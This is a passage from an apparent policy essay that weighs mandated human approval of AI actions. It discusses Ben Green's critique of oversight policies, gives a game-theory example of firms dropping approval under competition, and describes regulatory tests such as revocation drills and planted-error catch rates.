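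The legal scholar Ben Green made a broader case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. The policies can make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its mistakes from the people who chose it to the staff who were supposed to catch them.

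The argument for a mandate is that voluntary limits are most likely to fail when competition is strongest. Suppose two rival firms each earn 10 while both require approval. A firm that drops approval takes on an expected accident loss of 3, but it also wins business worth 4 from its rival if the rival keeps approval.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps approval | 10 | 6 |
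| Firm drops approval | 11 | 7 |

The firm earns 1 more by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. If competition were weaker, so that dropping approval won only 2 in business, each firm would earn more by keeping it and no law would be needed. The example leaves out harm to customers, which would strengthen the case for a mandate, and the time saved by working without approval, which would weaken it.

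A mandate solves this problem only if firms can't easily fake compliance, and approval is easy to fake. A firm under competitive pressure can keep the approval step, give each reviewer twice as many requests, and get most of the speed it would gain by removing the step. It would still have a named reviewer, as the rule requires, but no real oversight.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because few laws require approval of every action and the AI Act doesn't. They differ mainly on whether regulators can write oversight rules that firms would find hard to satisfy with paperwork alone. Green proposed requiring government agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt a system. A financial regulator could apply the same idea to a bank's payment agent by requiring a daily cap on what the agent pays out, a timed demonstration that staff can revoke its access, and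 a report of how many planted errors the reviewers caught. Competition would still push the bank to hurry its reviewers, but the regulator would see the effect in a falling catch rate.
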